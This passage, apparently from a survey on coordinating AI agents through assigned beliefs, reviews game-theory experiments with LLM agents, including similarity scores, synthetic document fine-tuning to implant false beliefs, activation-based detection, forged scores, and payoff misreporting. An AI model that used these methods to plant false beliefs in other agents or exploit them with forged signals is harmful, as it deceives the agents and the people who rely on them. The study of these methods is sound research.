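To describe this behaviour, Kundu and colleagues define a b-similarity equilibrium for symmetric games, in which all players have the same actions and payoffs. In this equilibrium, all players use the same strategy, and none expects to gain by switching to another. A player considering a switch assumes that each other player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. With b = 0, a player expects to switch alone, so the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. With b = 1, it expects everyone to switch together, so only the best common strategy is an equilibrium.

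Suppose that both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma defect and get 1 point each. A player that switches to cooperation expects 2 points with probability b and 0 otherwise, an average of 2b, so switching raises its expected score if b is above 1/2. Now suppose that both cooperate and get 2 points each. A player that switches to defection expects 1 point with probability b and 3 otherwise, an average of 3 − 2b, so switching raises its expected score only if b is below 1/2. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium when b is below 1/2, and mutual cooperation is the only one when b is above 1/2.

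The models followed this calculation fairly closely when the payoffs changed. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 1/2, and the models' behavior stayed qualitatively the same. Raising the rewards for mutual cooperation and for defecting alone to 5 and 6 points lowers the threshold to 1/5, and raising them to 10 and 11 lowers it to 1/10. With these higher rewards, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. Gemini switched to cooperation more sharply when it had more room to reason.

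Although Kundu and colleagues present b as a probability, it can also be read as a conjectural slope. A player with two actions can't take "one unit more", but it can raise its probability of cooperating. If both players cooperate with probability x and one considers y instead, it expects the other to cooperate with probability

x + b(y − x).

This is a straight line through the current point with slope b, like a duopolist's linear conjecture. The slope has a narrower range, because a probability must be between 0 and 1. A similarity score therefore can't support the unequal target in the commons game, which requires one player to believe the slope is 4.

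In the fishing game, a coordinator can support equal targets by having each player believe that, if it switches to a different catch, the other will switch to the same catch with probability b. For small changes, this belief has the same effect as a slope of b, so each player takes K/(3 + b), as before. With K = 1 and b = 1/2, each takes 2/7 and receives −2.100. This achieves more than four fifths of the possible gain over the Nash equilibrium, whereas the same belief leaves players of the Prisoner's Dilemma indifferent between their two actions. A coordinator can get most of the benefit with a modest b when agents can adjust their actions by degrees.

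Under some beliefs, the game has no equilibrium. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller gets that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Let b be the probability a seller assigns to the other copying its price change. At a common price of 2, a seller that raises its price to 5 expects to get 5b, which is more than 2 if b is above 2/5. At any higher common price, undercutting by 1 looks profitable if b is below 1/2. So when b is between 2/5 and 1/2, the sellers would not stay at any common price, and Kundu and colleagues prove that randomising between prices doesn't produce an equilibrium either.

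Larger groups are harder to steer this way. In a game with three players, each contribution to a common pool grows by half and is then split equally. The threshold is again 1/2, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude never contributed. Only Gemini contributed at high rates, starting at a score of 60%. Contributions in this game add up, so only the expected number of other contributors matters. Kundu and colleagues point out that at a score of 50%, both other players contribute only a quarter of the time. A model that puts too much weight on both contributing will contribute too rarely.

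A low score can also make outcomes worse where no steering was needed. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 5 each if both hunt the stag, and either can secure 3 by hunting a hare. Without a score, the models mostly hunted the stag. Low scores made them choose the hare more often, although mutual stag hunting is a Nash equilibrium without a score and remains one for every value of b.

### Causal and evidential reasoning

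GPT 5.4 mini defected even when the prompt described the other agent as 100% similar. It reasoned that defecting was better whatever the other agent did, and that the other agent, being similar, would reach the same conclusion and defect too.

An agent following causal decision theory would choose this way, because it would judge an action by its effects. The players choose at the same time, so neither can affect the other's choice. Defecting earns a player 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

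Under evidential decision theory, an agent should judge an action by the payoff it should expect given that it takes that action. If a player and its copy always choose alike, the player should expect 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. The player's choice is excellent evidence about what the copy will do, even though it doesn't affect the copy's choice.

The two theories disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to act. A causal reasoner objects that cooperating gives up a point without changing what the copy does. An evidential reasoner replies that pairs of causal reasoners reliably end up with 1 point each, while pairs of evidential reasoners get 2 each. A third view, functional decision theory, treats the two copies' choices as logically linked because the same procedure produces both.

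Philosophers could treat the question as a curiosity when it concerned people, who are never exact copies of each other, but it is a practical one for AI agents, since two of them may run on the same model. Kundu and colleagues don't try to settle which theory is right, but they note that a causal reasoner who sees similarity as mere correlation will defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the similarity score. An agent can therefore hold exactly the belief a coordinator intended and still not change its behavior.

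Some models alternated between the two kinds of reasoning. At a score of 80%, Claude sometimes gave the causal argument for defecting. At other times it calculated that cooperating would earn 1.6 points on average and defecting 1.4. These figures assume that the other agent makes the opposite choice whenever it doesn't make the same one, in which case cooperating earns more only at scores above 75%. More often, the models assumed that an agent that didn't follow them would defect, which gives the threshold of 50%. The two assumptions may help to explain why models switched to cooperating between 60% and 80% rather than at 50%.

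To find out why the models cooperated, Kundu and colleagues had another language model check the models' written reasoning for 17 possible justifications. Maximising one's own payoff was important at every score, and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. As scores rose, the models relied increasingly on superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's term for the idea that players in identical positions will reason their way to the same choice. Superrationality appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning at high scores. If the written reasoning reflects what drove the models' choices, the score changed their expectations without changing their goals, as a coordinator would want.

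Similarity also avoids the old objection that players in a one-shot game have no chance to react, because two copies can make matching choices without reacting to each other. If the players really are copies, the belief b = 1 is true, and it doesn't destabilize the target the way true beliefs about reactions do. When one fisher takes 0.30 by accident, a copy that has decided on 0.25 still takes 0.25, because the accident wasn't part of the shared decision.

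Stronger models may be easier to steer this way. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. Attitudes are only a rough guide to behaviour, though, and the models that played the games were chosen mostly to keep costs down.

### Scores with nothing behind them

In these first experiments, Kundu and colleagues had made up the scores. They then told five of the models that the scores came from a particular source, such as a set of decision-theory problems, an exam with expert-level questions, a test of moral judgement or a questionnaire about whether the agent would enjoy driving a bus. They expected the models to pay more attention to the relevant tests, and the prompt encouraged the models to think about relevance. The source made very little difference.

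Two of the sources produced scores by chance. An outside process rolled a die or tossed a coin many times for each agent, without using anything the agent wrote, and the score was how often the two agents' results matched. These scores therefore carried no information about how either agent decides. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated random scores as less informative than other scores, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score reached 100%. Gemini and Claude responded to random scores as they did to others, and GPT 5.4 mini ignored all scores.

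People make similar mistakes. Kundu and colleagues mention a 2004 experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. A coordinator may benefit when agents believe a score without proof, but so may a player that forges a score to exploit them.

Finally, Kundu and colleagues computed real similarity scores for the five models. They gave the models 150 questions from each of four benchmarks and measured how often two models gave the same answer. They also asked each model to judge its similarity to another from that model's answers, its explanations or both. Nearly all the scores were between 62% and 99%, but answer agreement was much lower on Humanity's Last Exam, the expert-level exam.

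The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma with these scores. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises each player's score from 1 point to 2, and the table shows the average share of this gain that the models achieved.

| Source of the score | Agreement between answers | Judged from answers and explanations | Judged from answers only | Judged from explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
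| Moral choices | 73% | 73% | 67% | 70% |
| Personality test | 71% | 63% | 40% | 80% |
| Decision-theory problems | 43% | 55% | 71% | 62% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2% | 62% | 41% | 57% |

The best of these results are better than they look, because GPT 5.4 mini was one of the five models. If it always defects and the other four always cooperate, the average gain is exactly 80%, counting every pairing equally and including each model's pairing with its own copy. But the average doesn't show which models lose out. When a model trusts a high score and cooperates with GPT 5.4 mini, it gets 0 and GPT 5.4 mini gets 3.

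Changing only the benchmark moved the result from 2% to 73%, even though every score in that column was accurate. A coordinator could therefore steer the models without lying, by choosing which accurate similarity score to report. On the exam, the models also often rated each other as highly similar, especially when they could read each other's explanations, even though their answers seldom agreed.

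### When agents can watch each other play

A one-shot game gives an agent no chance to test a similarity score against its rival's behaviour. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Gemini Pro play repeatedly. In one game, two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 in total. Each gets a share in proportion to its bid and pays that bid. At the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, the shares stay the same and each earns 0.9.

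The prompt stated that if all the agents bid less, their shares would stay the same and they would save money. It also advised the agent to match a low bid and to punish exploitation with a high one. The agents cut their bids and came close to the highest joint payoff. In one round, an agent that had bid 0.1 saw that the other had bid 0.2. It stayed at 0.1 because it conjectured that the other would react to the lower bid by reducing its own.

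This trust was fragile. Yao and colleagues describe the agents as maximising their own payoff plus a weighted share of the others' payoffs. In the commons game, such a weight has the same effect on a player's choice as a conjectural slope. The weight dropped to near zero as soon as a rival departed from the cooperative level, and it also shrank as the last round approached. Agents that could see only the total of all actions did not reach the joint optimum. An agent that didn't know its rival's payoffs assumed they were the same as its own, and lost confidence in this guess when market outcomes didn't match it. Yao and colleagues arrived at this description by reading the agents' reasoning and fitting equations to their moves, so it summarises these experiments and may not apply to other models.

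Kang (2026) studies where such learning leads in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. The agents play the same game repeatedly, see all past actions and care about future payoffs. Each starts with beliefs about the strategies its rivals might be using and updates them by Bayes' rule. Kang proves that, with probability 1, after some point play always stays close to what some approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game would produce.

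The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Each agent's initial beliefs leave some room for what the others will really do. An agent that gives the truth a probability of zero can never learn it.
- Each agent's plan eventually comes close to the best response to its own beliefs, at least in the situations that really arise.
- The game is outside a certain class in which learning and optimising get in each other's way. This excludes games such as rock–paper–scissors.

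Language models don't calculate best responses exactly, so Kang considers agents that draw one candidate strategy from their updated beliefs and respond to that. These agents satisfy the second assumption if their list of candidates is finite and contains the rival's true strategy, and if play eventually rules out the candidates they would respond to differently.

This still allows cooperation, because the Nash equilibria of a repeated game include restraint backed by punishment, such as the water owners taking 1/4 each when both value the future enough. But it limits what a false belief can achieve. An agent that expects its rival to take 0.25 and keeps seeing 0.30 will revise that belief. False beliefs can persist only about situations that never come up, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

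Once a fisher tests the belief by taking more, it starts to base its expectations on how the other fisher actually behaves, rather than on the coordinator's message. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, so a false belief could still outlast a short interaction. Beliefs about a rival's reaction also won't restrain agents that care little about the future, because in Kang's model the rival can react only in a later round.

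In another experiment, Kang supplied a belief directly. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played one of five games for at least 200 rounds, with 20 runs of each game. The prompt described a cooperative pair of strategies, one for each player, and asked the agent to expect its opponent to follow the opponent's strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players cooperate, but if one exploits the other, the exploited player defects for three rounds before forgiving.

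The copies used the belief in one of three ways. Some chose an action directly, with reasoning switched off. Others predicted the opponent's next move and then chose a reply. The rest picked from a list the strategy that the opponent seemed to be following, and used simulated future rounds to choose their own. The results cover rounds 190 to 200.

| How the agent used the belief | Rounds on the cooperative path, across the five games |
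|---|---|
| Chose an action directly | 0% |
| Predicted the next move and replied to it | 0% |
| Inferred a strategy and simulated future rounds | 99.5–100% |

All three had the same favourable belief, but it harmed the second. Mutual cooperation pays 3 in this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and defecting against a cooperator pays 5. An agent that predicts cooperation and considers only the next move will therefore defect. If it looked further ahead, it would see that defecting earns 5 once and then at best nothing for three rounds, instead of 3 every round.

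The commons game has the same problem. An agent that is told only that "the other will take 1/4" does best by taking 3/8. A coordinator has to describe how the rival would react to the agent's choice, and the agent has to be able to work out what follows from that description.

The near-perfect scores show that agents can carry out a plan that rests on a supplied belief. The experiment didn't test what happens when that belief is false, because both copies had the same instructions and each copy's behavior made the other's belief true. The successful agents also used a program that compared strategies for them. When these agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy private observations, they stayed on the cooperative path in 73% to 79% of rounds, compared with at most 15% for the simpler agents.

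### Training a belief into the model

An agent can see and question a belief stated in its prompt. A coordinator with access to the model's weights could instead train the belief in.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of making models believe false facts. Synthetic document fine-tuning worked best. In this method, a language model writes articles, textbook passages and papers as though the false fact were true, and the researchers then train the target model on them as if they were ordinary text. For each fact, they used 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They ran most of their tests on Llama 3.3 70B and implanted 24 facts, ranging from invented news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

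In everyday tasks, a persuasive prompt worked about as well as training for setting a belief. Models given a belief by either method used it when they wrote code or made rough estimates, even when the question didn't mention it. A third method, which edits selected weights directly, mostly failed.

Slocum and colleagues challenged the models' beliefs by telling a model that someone had just trained it on something false and asking it to answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the belief for four turns, pointing out the contradictions it caused. Prompted models often gave in, while trained models mostly kept their belief and sometimes tried to convert their opponent. Extra reasoning barely weakened the trained models' beliefs. A version of Qwen3-32B trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F recalled that 350°F was the common advice and still chose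 450°F.

Training was less reliable for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. So an agent can act on an implanted belief in one setting and reject it in another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns more generally that a model trained on synthetic documents may be playing a role, or that its belief may depend on the context.

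Training also leaves detectable traces in a model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on this activity that could distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, though not the most plausible ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that training on fewer documents, or mixing in more unrelated text, makes the traces fainter. But these steps also affect how strongly the model holds the belief, so a coordinator may have to choose between a belief that is hard to detect and one that is firmly held.

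The implanted facts in these experiments concern topics such as cakes, concrete, golf and drug approvals. None concerns how another agent would react to a change in the model's own behaviour, and Slocum and colleagues caution that their results cover isolated facts, not larger systems of connected beliefs. An implanted conjecture would also be tested harder than an implanted baking temperature, because the agent could check it in every round by changing its own action and watching what its rival did.

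A capable agent that knows the commons game might work out, without experimenting, that a self-interested rival would cut back. That would make "the other will match me" seem more like the false law of gravity than like invented news. "The other agent runs on the same model as you" is a more plausible belief to implant. It fits what an agent already knows about the world, and a rival's failure to match a larger catch doesn't directly refute it.

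## Testing whether agents gain by ignoring or misleading the coordinator

An agent may firmly hold a belief that its owner knows is wrong. Morri and colleagues concede that in practice players "may not trust, or accept" conjectures from a central body. A coordinator can estimate this risk in advance by comparing how well a player does when everyone complies and when it alone cheats.

### Ignoring the belief

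To test whether a player gains by ignoring its belief, the coordinator holds the other players at their target actions and computes the player's ordinary best response. If the target isn't a Nash equilibrium, at least one player gains by definition, so the useful result is how much each player would gain by switching to its best response.

In the commons game with K = 1, the target is for each player to take 1/4 of the resource. If player 2's belief about player 1 is a whole line, player 2 takes 1/4 whatever player 1 does. Player 1 then does best by ignoring its own belief and taking 3/8, which leaves 3/8 of the resource. Player 1's payoff rises from −2.079 to −1.962, and player 2's falls from −2.079 to −2.367. If both players ignore their beliefs, they return to the Nash equilibrium.

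| | Player 2 believes | Player 2 ignores the belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 believes** | −2.079 each | −2.367 for player 1, −1.962 for player 2 |
| **Player 1 ignores the belief** | −1.962 for player 1, −2.367 for player 2 | −2.197 each |

The coordinator solves the dilemma about fishing but creates a Prisoner's Dilemma about whether to accept the beliefs it assigns. Each player does better by ignoring its belief, whatever the other does, yet both players prefer both accepting their beliefs to both ignoring them.

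Player 1 gains more from cheating if player 2's belief specifies only a slope, because player 2 then yields. If player 1 drops its belief and the two keep adjusting to each other, they settle at 0.4 and 0.2, with payoffs of −1.833 and −2.526. A coordinator that expects cheating should therefore assign beliefs that specify whole lines.

A less ambitious target also reduces the gain from cheating. At 0.3 each, both players receive −2.120, which still gives them about two thirds of the possible gain over Nash. A player who cheats does best by taking 0.35, and receives −2.100. That is a gain of about 0.02 instead of 0.12, so even a small drawback to cheating, such as the effort of working out what to do, could be enough to deter it.

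Players have much more to gain by deviating in Olsder's game. At the true welfare optimum for the printed payoffs, player 1 chooses about 250 and player 2 about 126. If player 1 cuts its action to 178, its payoff rises from about 44,000 to 110,000, while player 2's falls from about 21,700 to −110,000. The total falls from almost 66,000 to about zero. If player 2 instead cuts its action to 91, its payoff rises to about 83,000 and player 1's falls to −78,000.

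In this game, player 1 can guarantee itself a payoff of zero by choosing 84, and player 2 can do the same by choosing 50. An obedient player gives up that guarantee and relies on its rival to obey too. An agent's cautious owner might therefore refuse the coordinator's belief even without planning to cheat.

### Looking at hidden data

The sellers whose price experiments follow a shared schedule have no explicit belief to ignore, but they can escape the schedule's effect by looking at each other's prices.

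In the two-seller market with almost perfectly synchronised trials, both sellers charge about 25 and earn 1,250 each. Suppose seller 1 starts recording seller 2's price and adds just enough independent variation to its own trials to separate the effects of the two prices. It then finds that raising its own price by one loses it three sales, rather than the two it saw before. Seller 1 moves to 20.7, and seller 2, which still can't see seller 1's price, moves to 24.1. Seller 1 now earns about 1,284 and seller 2 about 1,165. If both sellers do this, they return to a price of 20 and earn 1,200 each, so this is another Prisoner's Dilemma.

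At low correlations, however, seller 1 doesn't gain by looking. As in Possajennikov's geometry, a seller earns most when its conjecture equals its rival's real reaction slope. With perfect correlation, seller 2 raises its price by 0.2 for each unit that seller 1 adds. The schedule's conjecture of 1 is far too high, so seller 1 does better with the zero conjecture it gets by looking. With a correlation of 0.2, the real reaction slope is 0.17 and the schedule's conjecture is nearly right. Looking then reduces seller 1's revenue from 1,215 to 1,214.

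When the correlation is positive but below about 0.32, a seller in this market does better by not looking at the prices, whether or not its rival looks. A schedule with correlations in this range can raise prices to 21.4 and deliver almost half of the possible gain in revenue. A coordinator that accepts this smaller gain could leave the prices visible to the sellers.

Light and Wang show in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* that whether agents gain by ignoring or misleading the coordinator varies between markets. In their example, each seller's demand is 100 minus ten times its own price, plus b times its rival's price. Seller 2 already sees seller 1's price, and seller 1 decides whether to look at seller 2's.

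| Effect of rival's price (b) | Seller 1's conjecture if it doesn't look | Rival's real reaction slope | Revenue without looking | Revenue after looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 882 | 826 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 389.4 | 390.6 |

Light and Wang find the same ambiguity when a seller changes how often it experiments. They think sellers would find it hard to be strategic about such choices, because the best choice depends on demand, on the rivals' experiments and on what the rivals can see. That is a good reason to expect little planned cheating, but a seller could subscribe to a price-tracking service for other reasons, notice that its revenue has risen and keep the subscription.

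A seller can also cheat without looking at anything, by making larger trial changes than its rival. In the earlier example with unequal trial changes, the seller with the larger changes earned more, so each seller has an incentive to do this.

### Misreporting payoffs

Even in the semi-decentralised version, the coordinator needs the players' payoff functions. Often only the players know these, so the coordinator has to ask for them.

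Suppose the coordinator of the commons game asks how much weight each player puts on its own share. The true answer is 1 for both, but player 1 answers 2, claiming a payoff of

2 ln(x₁) + ln(1 − x₁ − x₂).

The coordinator maximises the total of the reported payoffs. It therefore divides the resource between player 1, player 2 and the remaining stock in the ratio 2:1:2, giving 0.4 to player 1 and 0.2 to player 2. Player 1's true payoff is −1.833, better than the −2.079 it would get by being honest. Player 2's payoff is −2.526.

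Player 1 has no reason to deviate afterwards, because 0.4 is its true best response to 0.2. Its catch will match its assignment, so comparing the two will not reveal the lie. However, the owner must also enter the false weight in player 1's own software, or simply tell the agent to take 0.4. Otherwise the agent would take only 0.3, because it would combine the true payoff with the conjecture the coordinator gives it, that player 2 takes x₁ − 0.2.

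Player 1 does even better by tripling its stated weight. The assignments become 1/2 and 1/6, and player 1 gets −1.792. If player 2 also lies, each player's best report is always 2 more than the other's, so no pair of reports is stable. As the stated weights climb, the coordinator assigns almost the whole resource. If the coordinator refuses any weight above 2, both players report 2 and each gets 1/3. This is the Nash equilibrium, so the coordinator brings no improvement, and a higher limit would make the outcome worse.

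A coordinator can run this test before collecting any reports. It assumes a plausible payoff function for each player, changes one player's report, recomputes the target, and scores the new target with that player's original function. If the score rises, the coordinator should expect false reports. Payments can make honest reporting worthwhile, but then the coordinator has to handle money.

The coordinator could instead infer payoffs from what players do. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which a regulator offers incentives for a sustainable choice and estimates each agent's profile from its past choices. The paper considers an agent that imitates another profile to get better incentives. The agent weighs these incentives against having to make choices that don't suit it.

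In the commons game, this loss is temporary. Suppose the coordinator watches ordinary play at the Nash equilibrium before it sets any beliefs. To pass for a player with a weight of 2, player 1 has to take 4/9 while player 2 takes 1/3, which lowers player 1's payoff from −2.197 to −2.315. But player 2 soon cuts back, and the two settle at 1/2 and 1/4. Player 1 then gets −2.079, which is more than it got before the pretence, even though the coordinator hasn't yet acted on it.

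### Users who mislead their own agents

Even without a coordinator, people can gain by giving false reports to agents that play on their behalf, although telling the truth would seem the obvious choice. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who enter their goals or costs into learning agents, as advertisers do with automated bidding. Each agent is a no-regret learner, meaning that its average payoff approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

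Their main example is a duopoly with a price of 1 − q₁ − q₂, in which each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit. The agents learn the Nash equilibrium for whatever costs the users report.

| Reported costs | Output of each firm | True profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both report 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| Firm 1 reports 3/8, firm 2 reports 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
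| Both report 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

A firm that understates its cost makes its own agent produce too much. The other firm's agent learns to produce less, and the liar gains more from this than it loses by overproducing. When both firms reason this way, each reports 2/5 in equilibrium and earns less than if both had told the truth.

These false cost reports have the same effect as conjectures. Two firms would choose the output of 1/5 if each had a conjectural slope of −1/2, which is how the other firm's agent really reacts. The user knows about this reaction and the agent doesn't, so the user reports a false cost that makes the agent act as if it knew. A coordinator that gives agents a slope of +1 would therefore work against users who want the effect of a negative slope.

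Kolumbus and Nisan call a game manipulation-free if telling the truth is a Nash equilibrium among the users. They prove that many games are not, including any game in which one player has a dominant strategy but would do better by committing to a different one, provided that users can vary their reports widely enough. In one small game, though, false reports by both users leave both better off, with payoffs close to 3 and 4, whereas the first user gets only 2 under truthful reports. In second-price auctions, users gain by misreporting their valuations to their agents, even though the auction rules make truthful bids optimal. In first-price auctions, users prefer to tell their agents the truth.

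A user can also replace the agent. A 2019 paper showed that, under mild assumptions, a player that stops using a no-regret algorithm while its opponent continues can get an average payoff arbitrarily close to that of a Stackelberg leader. A Stackelberg leader commits to an action and lets the other player respond. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) builds on this result by studying the harder case in which players know only their own payoffs.

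In the commons game, a leader that takes 1/2 gets −2.079 after the learner responds with 1/4, the same payoff the coordinator's target offers. A player that can lead therefore gains nothing by joining the scheme honestly, so the coordinator would have to promise it more than an equal share.

### Learning rules that depend on everyone's cooperation

Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, ask whether a better learning rule could remove these incentives. They test a rule for agents that see only their own past actions and payoffs. The rule leads these agents to the joint action with the highest total payoff in a broad class of games.

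Under this rule, each agent remembers a baseline action and payoff and is either content or discontent. A content agent almost always repeats its baseline action. If its payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent and tries actions at random. The higher the payoff it finds, the more likely it is to become content again. In the long run, the agents play the joint action with the highest total payoff almost all of the time, because they are collectively most likely to accept it.

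One setting controls how strongly low payoffs keep an agent from becoming content. Shah and Marden prove that an agent that doubles this setting doubles the weight of its own payoff in the total. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 0.5 each, and a lone defector gets 0.8 while its partner gets nothing. With equal weights, mutual cooperation has a higher total than lone defection, 1.0 compared with 0.8. If player 1 doubles its weight, the total for its lone defection rises to 1.6, above 1.5 for mutual cooperation, and the agents settle on that defection. Player 1's lie in the commons game has the same effect, but here player 1 only changes a setting in its own software, without being asked anything.

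Shah and Marden prove that for any rule that always leads to the highest total payoff when everyone follows it, there is a game in which an agent gains by deviating from it. The agent can do this by running the rule on distorted payoffs, such as 0.02 in place of 0.5 and 0.9 in place of 0.8. The other agents can't distinguish this from a game in which those are its real payoffs. Shah and Marden suggest that agents may need to communicate or coordinate to protect themselves against an agent that deviates.

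### Forged signals and partial trust

A cheat can give a language-model agent false beliefs about how another agent will react. For example, a forged similarity score could lead a model to cooperate with an agent that always defects. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could manipulate deployed agents with fabricated scores, and advise against using scores that nobody can verify.

A coordinator can test for this weakness by repeating their experiment with scores from coin tosses and die rolls, because an agent that trusts those scores will probably trust a forgery too.

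Distrust causes a different problem. Suppose the coordinator of the commons game gives both players a slope of 1, but player 1 believes only half of that and uses 1/2. If both keep their slopes fixed and adjust how much they take in response to each other, player 1 takes 4/13 and player 2 takes 3/13. Player 1 gets −1.952, while player 2, which fully believed the coordinator, gets −2.240. Player 2 does worse than at the Nash equilibrium, although nobody lied or ignored the coordinator.

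The coordinator might compensate by exaggerating. If it announces a slope of 2 and both players halve it, they reach the optimum. But if only player 1 halves it, player 2 gets −2.311, which is even worse. So the coordinator has to know how much each agent trusts it, and an agent gains by seeming more trusting than it is.

### Mixed populations

Agents that meet in practice will often run on different models, some of which may never have accepted the belief. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) paired four older open models in a 50-round Prisoner's Dilemma. When the prompt asked only for an action, the three larger models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B) cooperated in every round with copies of themselves and with each other. Llama-3-8B defected almost every time.

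Every pairing that included the small model ended in mutual defection. The reported distances from equilibrium, between 0.07 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 2, mean that each player cooperated in about three rounds at most. The large models didn't need sophisticated reasoning to defect, since an agent facing a defector gets 0 a round for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting protects them from exploitation, but it also prevents the outcome that a coordinator would want.

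Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the effect contagious, but they tested only pairs, so the experiment doesn't show defection spreading through a larger group. Cooperation also depended on what the actions were called. When they were "Circle" and "Square" instead of "Cooperate" and "Defect", the large models cooperated only 36% to 52% of the time. The small model was just as sensitive to presentation, cooperating in about half of the rounds when the prompt gave the same payoffs without naming the game.

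In a larger group, the scheme can survive one disbeliever. Suppose ten players share the commons, and each holds a slope of 1 about every other player. At the target, each takes 1/20 of the resource and gets −3.689. If one player reverts to the Nash assumption and the others adjust, that player takes about 34% and the other nine take about 3% each. The nine each get −4.432, still better than the −4.796 they would get at the Nash equilibrium. With two disbelievers, the remaining eight each get −4.973 and would do better if everyone stopped believing. A coordinator can use this calculation to find how many defections its scheme can survive.

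### What limits cheating

The simplest protection is for all the agents to have one owner who cares about their total payoff. When one player in the commons game cheats another, their combined payoff falls from −4.159 to −4.329, so someone who owns both has no motive to make them ignore beliefs, misreport payoffs or forge signals. This works for a wind farm or a company's own fleet of robots, but it doesn't protect against faults. In Shah and Marden's experiments on paper, when an agent is stuck on cooperating, its partner learns to defect, and an agent that acts at random keeps all the others from settling.

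Common ownership is less helpful when one company's model serves many customers. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) treats language models that each guide a share of the players as the real players, and proves that, under certain conditions, their one-shot equilibria produce the same outcomes as the Nash equilibria of the original game. The outcome depends on how often a model's customers meet each other. If two models each guide half of the fishers and the fishers meet at random, a change in one model's advice affects both sides half of the time. A model that maximises its own customers' payoffs will then act as if b = 1/2, which gives the same result as a similarity score of 50%.

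Other agents may be unable to work out a profitable deviation. For example, a pricing algorithm that fits a line to its own sales has no model of a rival. This protects a coordinator from the algorithm but not from users, who in Kolumbus and Nisan's work cheat by changing what they enter into their agents. The protection also fails when an agent can easily discover cheating by accident. If player 1 in the commons game takes 0.28 instead of 0.25 while the other player stays at 0.25, player 1's payoff rises at once to −2.028, and any agent that repeats what works will take even more.

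Repeated play can deter visible deviations. If players punish cheating by returning permanently to the Nash equilibrium, as in the repeated water duopoly, cheating in the commons game is unprofitable when each player values a period at least half as much as the one before. The temptation to cheat is larger in Olsder's game, where player 2 would have to value each period at least about 79% as much as the one before. But the threat of punishment doesn't work against a player that misreported its payoff, because that player takes exactly what the coordinator assigned. The threat works poorly against a seller that looks at hidden prices, since its rivals may notice only that their sales have changed. Repeated play may also be one of the weaker remedies for language models. In a comparison that Kundu and colleagues cite, binding contracts did best and mediation came second, ahead of repetition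 and reputation.

Audits can cover cases that repeated play misses. An auditor can compare catches with assignments, check whether a seller's software queries its rivals' prices, and recompute a similarity score from the agents' answers. Reported payoffs are much harder to check. A firm's accounts may reveal its costs, but no record shows how much a fisher values the fish left in the water.

An audit also needs a penalty to deter cheating. If the auditor detects one cheat in five, a player that would gain 0.118 by ignoring its belief must expect a penalty of at least 0.59 when caught, equivalent to losing about 45% of its catch. To deter a player from tripling its stated weight, the auditor would have to take about 76% of the catch. A coordinator that can confiscate this much could enforce quotas instead and would not need to set beliefs.

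## Making the believed reactions real

A coordinator doesn't need to deceive a player whose rival really will react. Suppose player 2 in the commons game waits until player 1 has fished and then takes the same amount. Player 1's belief b = 1 is now true. If player 1 takes 3/8 anyway, player 2 does too, only 1/4 is left, and player 1 gets −2.367 instead of −2.079. Player 1 no longer gains by ignoring the belief, and if it tests the belief by changing its catch, it will see player 2 match the change.

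Player 2 now has to carry out the reaction, but once player 1 has chosen 1/4, player 2 would do better with 3/8 than with a matching 1/4.

### Rules that tie one player's action to another's

In a reverse Stackelberg game, the leader announces a rule for responding to the follower and actually reacts according to it. *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) gives a small example in which the follower chooses u, the leader chooses v, and each minimises its own cost. The leader's cost is (u − 5)² + v² and the follower's is v² + u² − uv, so the leader would like u = 5 and v = 0.

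If the leader chooses v = 0, the follower chooses u = 0 and the leader's cost is 25. If the leader instead announces the rule v = 2u − 10, the follower's cost becomes 3u² − 30u + 100, which is lowest at u = 5. The rule then requires the leader to play v = 0, as it wanted. The leader's cost falls from 25 to 0, while the follower's rises from 0 to 25.

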